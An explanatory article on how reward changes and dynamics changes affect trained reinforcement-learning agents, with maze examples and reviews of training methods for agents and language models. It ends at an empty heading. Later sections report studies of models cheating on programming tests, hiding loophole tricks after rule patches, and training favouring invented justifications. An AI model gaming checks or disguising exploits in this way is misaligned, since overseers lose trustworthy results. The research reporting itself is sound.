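# Reward change and dynamics change: what each makes wrong in a trained agent, and why confusing them misleads safety arguments

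## What is the difference between changing an agent's reward and changing its environment's dynamics?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or robot, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. What it learns fits the conditions it learned in, and those can change in two ways. The reward may change, so that an outcome that used to bring a high reward now brings a low one. Or the environment's dynamics may change, so that an action that used to lead to one place now leads to another. Either change can turn good behaviour into bad and make the agent's estimates of what is worth doing wrong. But when only the reward changes, each action still leads where it did before, so an agent that has learned where actions lead can keep relying on that knowledge.

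### The decision problem

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper on agents that plan with inaccurate models, lists its six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics, a distribution over starting states, the reward function and a discount factor. The transition dynamics, T, give the probability T(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state, action or transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

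The same paper calls an MDP without its reward function an "environment" and an MDP without its transition dynamics a "task". In these terms, a reward change gives the agent a new task in the same environment, and a dynamics change gives it the same task in a new environment.

The agent controls only its policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes the probability of a whole run as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of what follows. Any one of these factors can change while the others stay the same.

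The agent tries to maximize its expected total discounted reward. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), here 10, which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Jensen offers three readings of the discount. The agent may simply prefer reward sooner, discounting may be a way to make learning less noisy, or there may be a probability of 1−γ at every step that the episode ends or the environment changes, so that later rewards deserve less weight.

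Two functions summarise the future. V(s) is the expected total of discounted reward from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a. Both depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards. For the best policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · [ R(s,a,s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. (For a policy that is not optimal, an average over that policy's own actions replaces the maximum.) T supplies the weights for the average, and R supplies the rewards that are added. Q combines both into a single number, and neither can be recovered from that number.

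Changing the rewards and changing the dynamics also affect a policy's value differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* writes the value of a fixed policy as the reward for each state and action multiplied by its discounted number of visits, then summed, and notes that this is linear in the rewards but nonlinear in the transition probabilities. For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a state and remains there with probability p, and the run ends otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state's value is 1/(1−0.9p). Doubling the reward doubles this value, whereas doubling p from 0.5 to 1 raises it from about 1.8 to 10.

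### One new value table with two causes

In a small example maze, an agent can go from A to either B or C. B leads to X, C leads to Y, and the run ends at X or Y. Entering X gives a reward of 10, entering Y gives a reward of 4, and there are no other rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going to B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going to C is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent should go to B.

If we swap the rewards, so that X gives 4 and Y gives 10, going to B is worth 3.6 and going to C is worth 9. If we instead keep the original rewards and swap the destinations, so that B leads to Y and C leads to X, going to B is again worth 3.6 and going to C 9.

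| | Original maze | Payments swapped | Destinations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| B leads to | X | X | Y |
| C leads to | Y | Y | X |
| Entering X pays | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Entering Y pays | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| V(B) and V(C) | 10 and 4 | 4 and 10 | 4 and 10 |
| Q(A, to B) | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Q(A, to C) | 3.6 | 9 | 9 |

The last two columns have the same values at A, B and C and the same best first move. The best route ends at Y after the payments swap, but at X after the destinations swap.

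*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which psychologists gave people a task much like the maze. Participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw shortened sequences that began at the second stimulus. One condition swapped the final rewards, while the other swapped the third stimuli, each still followed by its original reward. Finally, participants said which opening stimulus they preferred, although they had not seen either since the change. Researchers had traditionally taken success in both conditions as a sign of the same ability, planning with a model of the task.

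### Defining the two changes

A reward change replaces the reward function R and leaves the transition probabilities T the same, while a dynamics change replaces T and leaves R the same. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) gives a more general form with a series of transition functions and a series of reward functions, where each function holds from one change point to the next. Both series use the same change points, so R and T may well change at the same time, and a change to only one of them is a special case.

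Researchers fairly often study reward changes and dynamics changes separately. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning as conditions change, describes work on changing rewards alone, changing transitions alone, and changing both together. Changing both is usual in meta-learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. An agent that pursues one goal after another in a fixed world faces only reward changes, and the review notes that it can keep learning about the parts of the world that stay the same. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) considers an agent that trains in one setting and then has to act in another where only the transition function differs. Earlier work assumed that the dynamics change smoothly, but this paper instead limits the total change between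 training and use, which allows for a sudden change.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and which adapt only through the record of recent experience they receive as input. For Run and Ding, the practical question is which part of that record has become misleading. After a reward change, a run that was once a good example demonstrates the wrong behavior, and the reward labels in the record may need to be reinterpreted. After a dynamics change, the evidence about which action led to which outcome becomes misleading. In the maze, the record "B led to X" still holds if the rewards are swapped, but not if the destinations are.

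Run and Ding conclude that success with one kind of change cannot substitute for success with another as evidence that an agent can adapt. Their example compares an openly announced reward switch with a hidden, recurring change of dynamics. The two changes also differ in visibility and timing, so the example cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the dynamics themselves. Their caution is still justified, because an agent can pass a test with announced reward switches by reading the announcement. They also list six other sources of change, including faulty sensors and actions that come to mean something else. Some of these count as reward or dynamics changes in the MDP. For example, if the moves "to B" and "to C" swap effects at A, T has changed, so this is a change of dynamics.

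### Outdated behaviour and half-updated behaviour

An agent stores much of what it learns and reuses it without recomputing it. These stored quantities include value estimates, a policy, a model and recorded experience. A stored quantity is stale if it was correct for the earlier reward or dynamics and the agent has not yet updated it for the current ones. Policy inconsistency is a mismatch between what the agent does and what would be best under the current reward and dynamics.

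Stale values do not always cause bad behavior. Suppose the reward at X falls from 10 to 8. Going to B is now worth 7.2, so the stored value of 9 is wrong, but B is still the better choice, so the agent behaves well.

A mismatch can take two forms. In the simpler one, the agent still competently does what was best before the change. After either swap, an agent that still goes to B collects 4 when it could have collected 10.

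The other form is half-updated behaviour, which is best for neither the old situation nor the new one. It can arise if A has a third option, an exit that pays 5 at once. In the original maze the exit is worse than B, 5 against 9, and after either swap it is worse than C by the same margin. After the swap, the agent goes to B out of habit, collects 4 instead of 10, and eventually lowers its estimate for B to 3.6. It has not visited C since the swap, so its estimate for C is still the old 3.6. The exit now looks best, so the agent takes it, and unless it explores, it may keep doing so indefinitely.

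The half-updated agent takes the exit and earns 5, which is more than the outdated agent's discounted return of 3.6. But a partial update can also do worse than none. If a reward change had also cut the exit's payment to zero, the half-updated agent would have earned nothing, less than an agent that had learned nothing. Half-updated behaviour is also harder to interpret. Going to B makes sense in the old maze, but taking the exit makes sense in neither the old maze nor the new one. It would be the right choice in a third maze where both corridors end in a payment of 4.

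### Two traps of notation

The word "dynamics" can obscure the difference between the two changes. Many texts use it for the joint distribution p(s′,r|s,a), the probability of a next state and a reward together. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so, and calls a problem non-stationary whenever this distribution varies over time. Jensen uses the word in the same way. Under that usage, a change to the reward alone counts as a change of dynamics. The two can be separated by splitting the joint distribution into T(s′|s,a) and the probability of the reward given s, a and s′. A reward change alters the second factor, and "dynamics" is best reserved for T.

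The other trap is less obvious and causes more trouble. Many papers write the reward as r(s,a), a function of the state and the action, with no mention of where the action leads. If the reward really depends on the state entered, then r(s,a) is an average:

r(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · R(s,a,s′)

Because T appears on the right-hand side, a dynamics change alters r(s,a) even though R is fixed. In the maze, the expected reward for moving on from B falls from 10 to 4 when the destinations swap, although the reward at each destination stays the same. The same holds for partial changes. If B leads to X with probability 0.8 and to Y otherwise, the expected reward is 8.8; if the probability of X drops to 0.5, it is 7. Someone who tracks r(s,a) would wrongly report a change of reward in both cases.

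None of this happens if the reward is attached to the action. Suppose leaving B gives a reward of 10 and leaving C gives 4, wherever they lead. Swapping the destinations then leaves r(s,a) unchanged, and because the run ends at X or Y, it also leaves every value in the table unchanged. Whether the swap matters therefore depends on whether the reward is for the action or for the destination.

The choice of notation can determine whether a general claim is true. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which defines reward on states and actions, notes that at γ = 0 a policy's value does not depend on the transition dynamics, because only the immediate reward counts. This fails when reward is given for arrival, since an agent at B that cares only about its next reward gets 10 before the destinations swap and 4 after. Another convention avoids the difficulty by giving the reward for being in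 a state, which *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* writes as R(s). A dynamics change then leaves the reward table intact, but each reward comes one step later, so going to B in the original maze would be worth 8.1 instead of 9.

### When only the starting situation changes

A third kind of change, easily mistaken for the other two, alters only the distribution of starting states and leaves R and T the same. Suppose the agent has always started at A and now starts at C. Its discounted return falls from 9 to 4. If it instead starts at A half the time and at C half the time, its average return is 6.5. In both cases the average return drops, but the true value of every state and action stays the same, and so does the best action in each state. A fall in average return alone is therefore not evidence that the reward or the dynamics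 has changed.

Behaviour can also get worse when an agent enters states it has little or no experience of. Jensen trained an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, always starting from the same corner and always choosing the action that looked best. It learned good values near its usual route but not for distant states it rarely or never reached. To get accurate values across the whole grid, Jensen had to start the runs at random places. If placed in a far corner, the original agent may act badly because it lacks experience there. Its estimates for that corner are not stale, since they were never correct under any earlier conditions.

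### Model-based and model-free agents

How much damage a change does depends on what the agent has stored. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, contrast model-based methods, which compute the value of each candidate action from scratch, with model-free methods, which store values computed in advance. (The successor representation of their title, a stored table of expected future visits to each state, lies in between.)

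A model-based agent learns a transition model, which estimates T, and a reward predictor, which estimates R, and plans with both. At A, it would predict that going to B and then X earns a reward of 10, which is worth 9 after being discounted once. Jensen combines the two estimates into one learned function for next state and reward, but it is useful to separate them because a reward change makes the reward predictor wrong and leaves the transition model right. This kind of planning needs relatively little experience but a lot of computation, since the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the depth of the search. Many planners therefore search only a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest, so a model-based agent may also have stored values that become outdated. Jensen also simulated a reward change in which, after 40 episodes, the goal moved to another place in the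 grid and the old location began to give a reward of −5. The model-based agent adapted rapidly, while an agent that relied on learned state values did not. However, Jensen had updated the model-based agent's reward function to match the change, and the other agent had no mechanism for using such an update. The comparison therefore shows what planning can do with a correct new reward function, but not how an agent would get one.

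A model-free agent stores values or a policy and has no separate model of the environment. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps one number for each pair of state and action. After every step, it shifts that number a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest stored number for the next state. Learning the numbers takes many repetitions, but choosing an action then takes almost no computation, because the agent just looks up the numbers for its present state and picks the largest. In the maze, such an agent would hold 9 and 3.6 for its two moves at A, with no record of X, Y, or why one number is larger.

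## Which stored quantities go out of date in a model-free agent?

A model-free agent may store value estimates, a policy and a replay buffer of recorded experience. Some agents also keep a critic, a set of value estimates used only to train the policy. Reward changes and dynamics changes make the value estimates, policy and critic out of date in much the same way. The agent can correct the old records in its buffer after a reward change, but it needs new ones after a dynamics change.

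### Value estimates

After either swap in the maze, the stored values for the two moves at A, 9 and 3.6, should become 3.6 and 9. Q-learning corrects them gradually. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves a stored value halfway towards its target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The correction starts at B and C. On the first trip through B after the swap, the target for Q(A, to B) is still 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the stored value at B is still 10. The agent then receives 4 instead of 10 on leaving B, and the value at B drops to 7. The estimate at A doesn't fall until the second trip, when it drops to 7.65. Jensen describes the prediction error spreading backward in the same way, from where the reward occurs to the states before it. With one-step updates, a change in the reward at the end of a twenty-step corridor takes twenty trips to affect the value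 of the first step.

Suppose the agent has relearned B and C, so that it now stores 4 and 10 there. One visit by each route then gives:

Q(A, to B) = 9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 9) = 6.3

Q(A, to C) = 3.6 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 3.6) = 6.3

The two moves tie. A second visit by each route gives 4.95 and 7.65, and from then on the agent prefers C.

This assumes that the agent tries both routes. An agent that always takes the move with the highest stored value keeps going to B. Its estimate for B falls to 6.3, 4.95, then 4.275, halving the distance to 3.6 each time without ever reaching it. The estimate for C stays at exactly 3.6, so the agent never switches, although C is now worth 9. This result depends on the particular rewards. If leaving B now paid 3, the estimate for B would fall towards 2.7 and the agent would soon try C. If A still had the exit that pays 5, the agent would take the exit after two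 visits to B.

Q-learning's guarantee of finding the best policy assumes that the agent keeps sampling every action in every state. The common way to ensure this, as Jensen explains, is to act at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two moves, an agent that prefers B still tries C on one visit in twenty. If its value for C is also out of date, the first such visit raises only that value, from 4 to 7, and the second raises Q(A, to C) to 4.95. That takes about forty trips on average, by which time the estimate for B has fallen almost to 3.6, so the agent switches to C.

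All these numbers are the same for both swaps. The agent gets a reward of 4 for leaving B either way, because after the reward change it enters X, which now gives 4, and after the dynamics change it enters Y, which already gave 4. The update uses only the 4, so this agent cannot tell a reward change from a dynamics change.

Other dynamics changes make fewer stored values wrong. If the moves "to B" and "to C" swapped effects at A but the corridors stayed the same, the values at B and C would still be right, and only the two values at A would need correcting. Whether the reward or the dynamics change, the stored value of an action in a state can go out of date only if the agent could encounter the changed reward or transition from that action onward.

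There is also a limit on how wrong a reward change can make the values. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical analysis of how the best policy depends on the reward, restates a standard result. If no single reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9. In the maze, rewards change by 6 and values change by at most 6, far below the limit, because each run gives only one reward.

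### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

If both rewards in the original maze double, to 20 and 8, the moves at A are worth 18 and 7.2. Every stored value is now half of what it should be, but the agent still correctly goes to B. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

Adding the same number to every reward is riskier, because routes differ in length. In the maze where the exit gives a reward of 5, subtracting 5 from the reward at every step makes the exit worth 0 and the route through B worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the exit becomes the best choice.

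Potential-based shaping is a subtler reward change that is safe in this respect. A designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number, and adds the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state adds γ times its potential to the agent's reward, and leaving it subtracts the potential, so the two amounts cancel after discounting. If Φ is 0 wherever a run ends, only the potential of the starting state remains. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the ranking of the actions stays the same. *RHyVE* (2026), a paper on switching rewards during training, traces the technique to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999.

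The best policy stays the same, but an agent with stale values can still choose worse actions for a while. Let Φ be 20 at C and 0 everywhere else in the original maze. Moving to C now brings a bonus of 18, and leaving C brings 4 − 20 = −16. The move to C is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 16 = 3.6. But on its first exploratory visit, the agent adds the bonus to its old value for C and raises Q(A, to C) to 12.6, above the 9 for B. It then chooses C three more times before the penalty for leaving C lowers the estimate to 8.1 and the agent returns to B.

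### The replay buffer

A replay buffer stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the agent trains on samples from it. A reward change makes the recorded reward wrong, and a dynamics change makes the recorded next state wrong.

Suppose the maze agent's buffer records that leaving B gave a reward of 10 and led to X, and that leaving C gave a reward of 4 and led to Y. After the rewards swap, someone who knows the new reward function can relabel these records, replacing 10 with 4 and 4 with 10. Training on the corrected buffer then brings the values at A to 3.6 and 9 without any new steps in the maze. This works even for the agent that never explores, because its record that C leads to Y is still correct, and leaving C now gives a reward of 10.

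Relabelling doesn't help after the destinations swap. X still gives a reward of 10 and Y a reward of 4, so the relabelled records are identical to the old ones, and replaying them pulls the values of the two moves at A back towards 9 and 3.6. If half the sampled records for each corridor date from before the swap, the values at B and C both settle around 7, and the two moves at A tie at 6.3. The agent needs new experience, and it needs to drop the old records or at least use them less.

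Relabelling requires the buffer to contain whatever the new reward depends on. If a robot's designers decide to penalise noise and the buffer holds no sound measurements, they cannot relabel it. The old experience must also include the behaviour that the new reward favours.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is an early method built on this idea. A teacher watches pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better behaviour in each pair. The method uses these choices to fit a reward model, a network that predicts a reward for each step, and the robot learns to maximize the predictions. Each new batch of choices changes the reward model, so the robot faces a long series of reward changes while its body and surroundings stay the same. Christiano and colleagues had earlier handled this with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and so waste older data.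 *PEBBLE* instead keeps the whole buffer and relabels all of it every time the reward model changes.

The first relabelling is the most drastic. Before the teacher gives any feedback, the robot explores and earns a "curiosity" reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. The method later replaces all of these rewards with the reward model's predictions, so the exploratory experience becomes training data for a different goal.

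In ten runs on one task with a four-legged walking robot, relabelling improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further. Across three locomotion tasks, the full method with 1,400 comparisons matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. The on-policy alternative did not match the same on-policy method trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

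Later systems do the same. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies, each with its own buffer, and relabels every buffer after each update of the shared reward model. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to traffic control, with a language model in place of the human teacher.

Some other ways of editing or sampling a buffer look similar but serve different purposes. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that prioritised replay changes how often the agent samples a record but not the record's content, so a wrong label stays wrong. Hindsight relabelling takes a run that missed its goal and treats the state it reached as the goal. This works because the rule, a reward for reaching the goal, has not changed. The same paper examines hindsight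 relabelling of the weights an agent gives to several competing objectives, and finds that the agent can end up covering a narrower range of preferences.

### The policy and the critic

A stored policy goes out of date when the best action changes, whatever the cause. The policy doesn't predict reward, so the agent can't correct it by comparing predicted reward with actual reward and needs some other signal.

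This matters most for language models, since their main stored quantity after reinforcement learning is the policy in their weights. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, usually trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from the present state. An action's advantage is the difference between how it turns out and the critic's estimate. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

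Suppose that after either swap in the maze, the stale critic still gives A, B and C values of 9, 10 and 4. The simplest advantage uses the reward from one step and the critic's estimate of the rest. For the move to B it is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and for the move to C it is 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4. Training would therefore discourage the move to C, which is now the best one. If the agent instead waits until the end of the run and counts the rewards it received, the advantages are −5.4 for B and 0 for C, which correctly ranks C above B.

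PPO usually blends the two with a setting called λ, where 0 means one step and 1 means the full run. In this example the advantages are −5.4λ for B and −5.4(1−λ) for C, so the agent learns in the right direction whenever λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.95, the advantages are −5.13 and −0.27. At λ = 1, a stale critic makes learning noisier but doesn't favour one action over another, because the critic subtracts the same amount from every action in a given state.

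*RHyVE* compares three ways of handling a planned reward switch. The first, a hard switch, is its practical default and changes the reward while keeping both policy and critic. The second keeps the policy but resets the critic, which removes the stale values along with anything useful in them. The third uses the old critic as the potential Φ in potential-based shaping. *RHyVE* warns that this helps only if the old critic is informative enough, since it can otherwise inject stale or noisy values. Shaping works badly in the maze because, after the rewards are swapped, the shaped reward is 0 for moving to B and −5.4 for moving to C. This favours the agent's old route at first, although C is still the best choice over the whole run.

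Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another popular algorithm for language models, has no critic that could go out of date. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them with the current reward function and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose two of four answers score 1 and two score 0. The average is 0.5, and training favours the two that scored 1. If the developers reverse the scoring, training favours answers like the other two from the next group onward.

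But the stale policy still generates the answers in the group. If all four show the old behaviour and get the same score, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. The maze agent that never visits C has the same problem.

Training without a critic can also have drawbacks. In a preliminary experiment with a language-model agent, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) used a training loop that compared answers within groups and had no critic. On one task, the agent's reward drifted below that of random behaviour. An optimizer with a critic later succeeded on a control task where the first loop had stagnated, but it also updated the policy differently, so the critic may not explain the success. On the original kind of task, reward didn't rise with this optimizer either.

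### Frozen policies

Developers often deploy a language model as a frozen policy, without further learning. The reward function scored the model's outputs only during training, so editing it afterwards does not change the model's weights.

A maze agent with a frozen policy always goes to B. If someone swaps the rewards, it still ends at X but gets a different score. If someone swaps the destinations, the same move takes it to Y. The policy is equally outdated in both cases, but only the dynamics change affects where the agent ends up.

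When a language model only writes text, its dynamics can hardly change. Xu treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the next state is the old text with the token added. Once a model uses tools, its environment can change. For example, a software update might make a command delete files that it used to archive. The model would issue the same command with a different result, and the tool's reply would then appear in its text and might change what it does next. Editing the reward function produces no such reply, so a frozen model can respond to the edit only if someone mentions it in the prompt or the model finds other evidence of it.

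Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether training on a reward produces a system that wants reward, and so about whether a model would change its behaviour if it found out that the reward had changed. Sceptics point out that policy-gradient methods such as PPO use reward to make some actions more likely in some situations, which need not create any representation of reward in the network, let alone a desire for it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may simply have learned to put rubbish in bins. If it later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it. Some theorems show that a learner will end up maximizing reward if it tries everything, but a real agent never presses the button often enough to learn the habit.

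Critics reply that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. A capable model that predicts which actions will score well, and takes them, should outscore one that tries to do the task, at least where the highest-scoring action isn't the one that does the task. Such cases will exist because real reward functions are imperfect. Others accept the sceptics' account of training but see little new in it, because earlier work on deceptive models already assumed that nobody knows how to make a system pursue a specified reward. The sceptics' argument also covers only some algorithms, since an agent that plans with a reward predictor is much closer to a reward maximizer.

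Editing the reward function cannot change the weights of a frozen policy. Whether a given model has learned to act on its beliefs about how it will be scored is still an open question, and the answer may well differ between models. If a model has learned this, telling it about a reward change could alter its behaviour immediately, without any training.

### When a small reward change moves the best policy

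A tiny reward change can also make a stored policy out of date. Xu shows that a small change in rewards changes values only slightly but can change the best policy abruptly, because that policy picks the action with the highest value, however small the margin.

A small enough reward change leaves a clearly best action best, but when two actions tie, even the smallest change can decide between them. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied action by ε and then using the Bellman equation to find a reward function that would produce the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε. In the maze, if X and Y both give a reward of 10, the two moves tie at 9. If the reward at Y rises to 10.01, going to C becomes the only best move. An agent that had divided its choices evenly among ten tied actions would have to shift 90 per cent of its probability to the new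 best action.

Ties are probably common in language-model training. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the same score to a huge number of texts.

Xu also analyses a standard remedy, entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus, scaled by a temperature α, for keeping the agent's choices somewhat random. The policy's probabilities can then shift by at most the change in reward divided by 2α(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and a reward change of 0.01, this limit is 5 percentage points for α = 1, but 500 percentage points for α = 0.01, which is no restriction. The guarantee therefore requires giving up some reward, since the agent must sometimes take worse actions, and it doesn't cover training without discounting (γ = 1).

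The best policy can jump even when keeping the old one would lose little reward. The agent that keeps going to B when the reward at Y is 10.01 loses 0.009. In general, if no reward changes by more than ε, an agent that keeps the old best policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The jump becomes serious when the tied policies differ in something the reward doesn't measure. For example, a model may earn the same score for reasoning honestly as for guessing and inventing a justification. A very small change in reward can then make training favor the invented justification, with little change in the score.

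Xu's experiments provide weaker evidence than the theory. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. Another run used the same data but a slightly modified safety reward model, and the two resulting models performed quite differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. But Xu doesn't quantify the modification, and repeated runs would have made the comparison more convincing, since random variation between runs can also produce different models. A further run kept the original reward models but removed about 200 ambiguous prompts from the data, and that also made a large difference. So the final policy may be sensitive to many kinds of small changes, including changes to the reward.

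These were also separate training runs from the same starting model. They show that different rewards can lead to different policies, but not what happens when the reward changes after a policy has settled.

### Rewards that changed partway through training

Several recent studies changed the reward partway through training, or trained a model further under a new one. In the simplest case, the old behaviour fades. *Reward Inflation* (2026) trained a simulated two-legged runner to run forwards for a million steps, then rewarded it for running backwards. The runner's body and the physics stayed the same. Agents recovered with and without the paper's method, a 2 per cent "inflation" of rewards, but those trained with it recovered faster at first. With eight runs per version, the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

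Good habits can also fade when the reward changes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models trained to have a certain character were then rewarded for cheating on programming tasks. All the models had rarely cheated before this. On one benchmark, where the tests conflict with the task, cheating rose to 52 per cent in a model that had learned its rules as assigned and to 13 per cent in one whose rules were grounded in values. With ordinary training on programming tasks instead, the figures were 0.5 and 6.4 per cent, so most of the increase came from the reward for cheating rather than from further training.

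Replaying old experience can stop a network from losing learned behaviour when the reward changes. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks first learned acceptable conduct from humans and then entered a "sandbox" that rewarded only finishing the task. In networks without replay, the probability of violating that conduct rose from below 0.001 to at least 0.999. In a network that kept replaying all its earlier experience, it was at most 0.0001. The replayed experience still carried the old reward labels, so relabelling it with the sandbox reward should remove the protection. Early experience also had a lasting effect when the order was reversed. Some learners that began with 2,000 generations in the sandbox still violated the conduct about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations with humans.

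Behaviour can also persist because the model never tries the alternative. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied when language models abandon a familiar action that has stopped working. After reinforcement learning, models that had already switched sometimes did so more often when it helped and less often when it did not. When the researchers made switching rare in the original training text, the models did not discover it through reinforcement learning and switched even less often afterwards.

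In other cases a behaviour survives a reward change because it is still the best way to earn reward, so nothing is stale. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) let models search for loopholes in simulated rules and patched the rules during training. The models kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds. Many patches blocked only the visible version of a trick, so the models often used the same trick in a less obvious form. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used a language model that reads the trainee's answers during training and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward model encourages. The penalties suppressed habits that otherwise spread to most answers.

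*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the way a model earned its past rewards can change how fast it learns next, even if its current answers give no sign of it. So far the evidence comes from small models. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) found that models improved more when they trained first without rewards and then with them than when they had rewards throughout.

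Fine-tuning on example texts is a loose parallel, though it involves no reward. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reported that models tend to return to their original behaviour when later training reverses earlier fine-tuning, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that they do so rapidly however long the earlier fine-tuning lasted. These findings don't establish whether a model would return as quickly if its reward changed back.

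### What each change does to each stored quantity

The table assumes that the reward depends on the state the agent enters, as in the maze.

| Stored quantity | After a reward change | After a dynamics change | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimates | Stale if the changed payment still lies ahead | Stale if the changed transition still lies ahead | New visits, or replay of correct records |
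| Policy | Stale if the best action has changed | Stale if the best action has changed | Further training that includes the better action |
| Critic in PPO | Stale like other values, and can misdirect training | Stale like other values, and can misdirect training | Retraining or a reset; a high λ limits the harm |
| Group average in GRPO | Computed afresh, so never stale | Computed afresh, so never stale | Nothing needed |
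| Reward labels in the buffer | Wrong | Right for the recorded next state | Relabelling |
| Next states in the buffer | Still valid | Wrong | New experience in place of the old |
| Frozen policy | Same actions and same results, but a different score | Same actions, different results | Retraining, or new information in its input |

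## Can a model-based agent simply replan after its reward changes?

In principle, a model-based agent can simply replan once it has corrected its reward predictor. But many of the agents researchers have tested failed to do this, even in simple tasks. Some planned with values left over from the old reward. Others learned the new rewards badly, or had a transition model that was only good enough for the old goal.

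### The ideal case

Suppose a model-based agent has learned the original maze, and the reward for entering X then falls from 10 to 3 while the reward for Y stays at 4. Someone places the agent at B a few times, so it receives the new reward but never passes through A or C. Its reward predictor now gives 3 for X. Back at A, it calculates that going to B is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and going to C is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it goes to C. A Q-learning agent with the same experience also learns that going from B to X is worth 3, but its stored value for going from A to B is still 9, so it goes to B.

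After a dynamics change, the agent instead corrects its transition model and keeps its reward predictor. If B now leads to an empty room, it changes one entry in the model and again finds that C is better.

This works only if the agent uses the corrected prediction wherever it is relevant and its other predictions stay accurate while it learns the new one. Jensen's planning agent didn't have this problem because it was given the new reward function and didn't have to learn it.

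### The LoCA experiments

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known test without such help. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation, and the test is based on experiments that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit in people and animals. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. At first, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and everything else gives 0. Then the reward at T1 falls to 1, while the dynamics stay the same. From most places, the best route leads to T1 before the change and to T2 after it.

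The agent first trains from starting points all over the environment until it has learned the original task. In the second phase, the reward at T1 becomes 1, and every training run starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent can't leave. It can learn the new reward there but sees nothing outside the zone, and nobody tells it that anything has changed. In the third phase, it trains everywhere again.

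The original version of the test used a score called the LoCA regret to measure how much training the agent still needed in the third phase. The score counts training steps, each weighted by the share of test runs that fail to reach T2. In a small grid, an agent that learned a one-step model and replanned fully at every step scored zero. It still scored zero when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth or added irrelevant features to its states, although both changes greatly slowed its learning from scratch. Q-learning scored about 39,500, and Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that spreads each update back over recent steps, scored about 14,900.

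Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They looked at the second phase, because most learning methods can adapt in the third, when the agent sees everything again. An agent that trained only near T1 passes if it can now earn close to the best possible return from anywhere, and otherwise fails.

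### Planners that did worse than a habit

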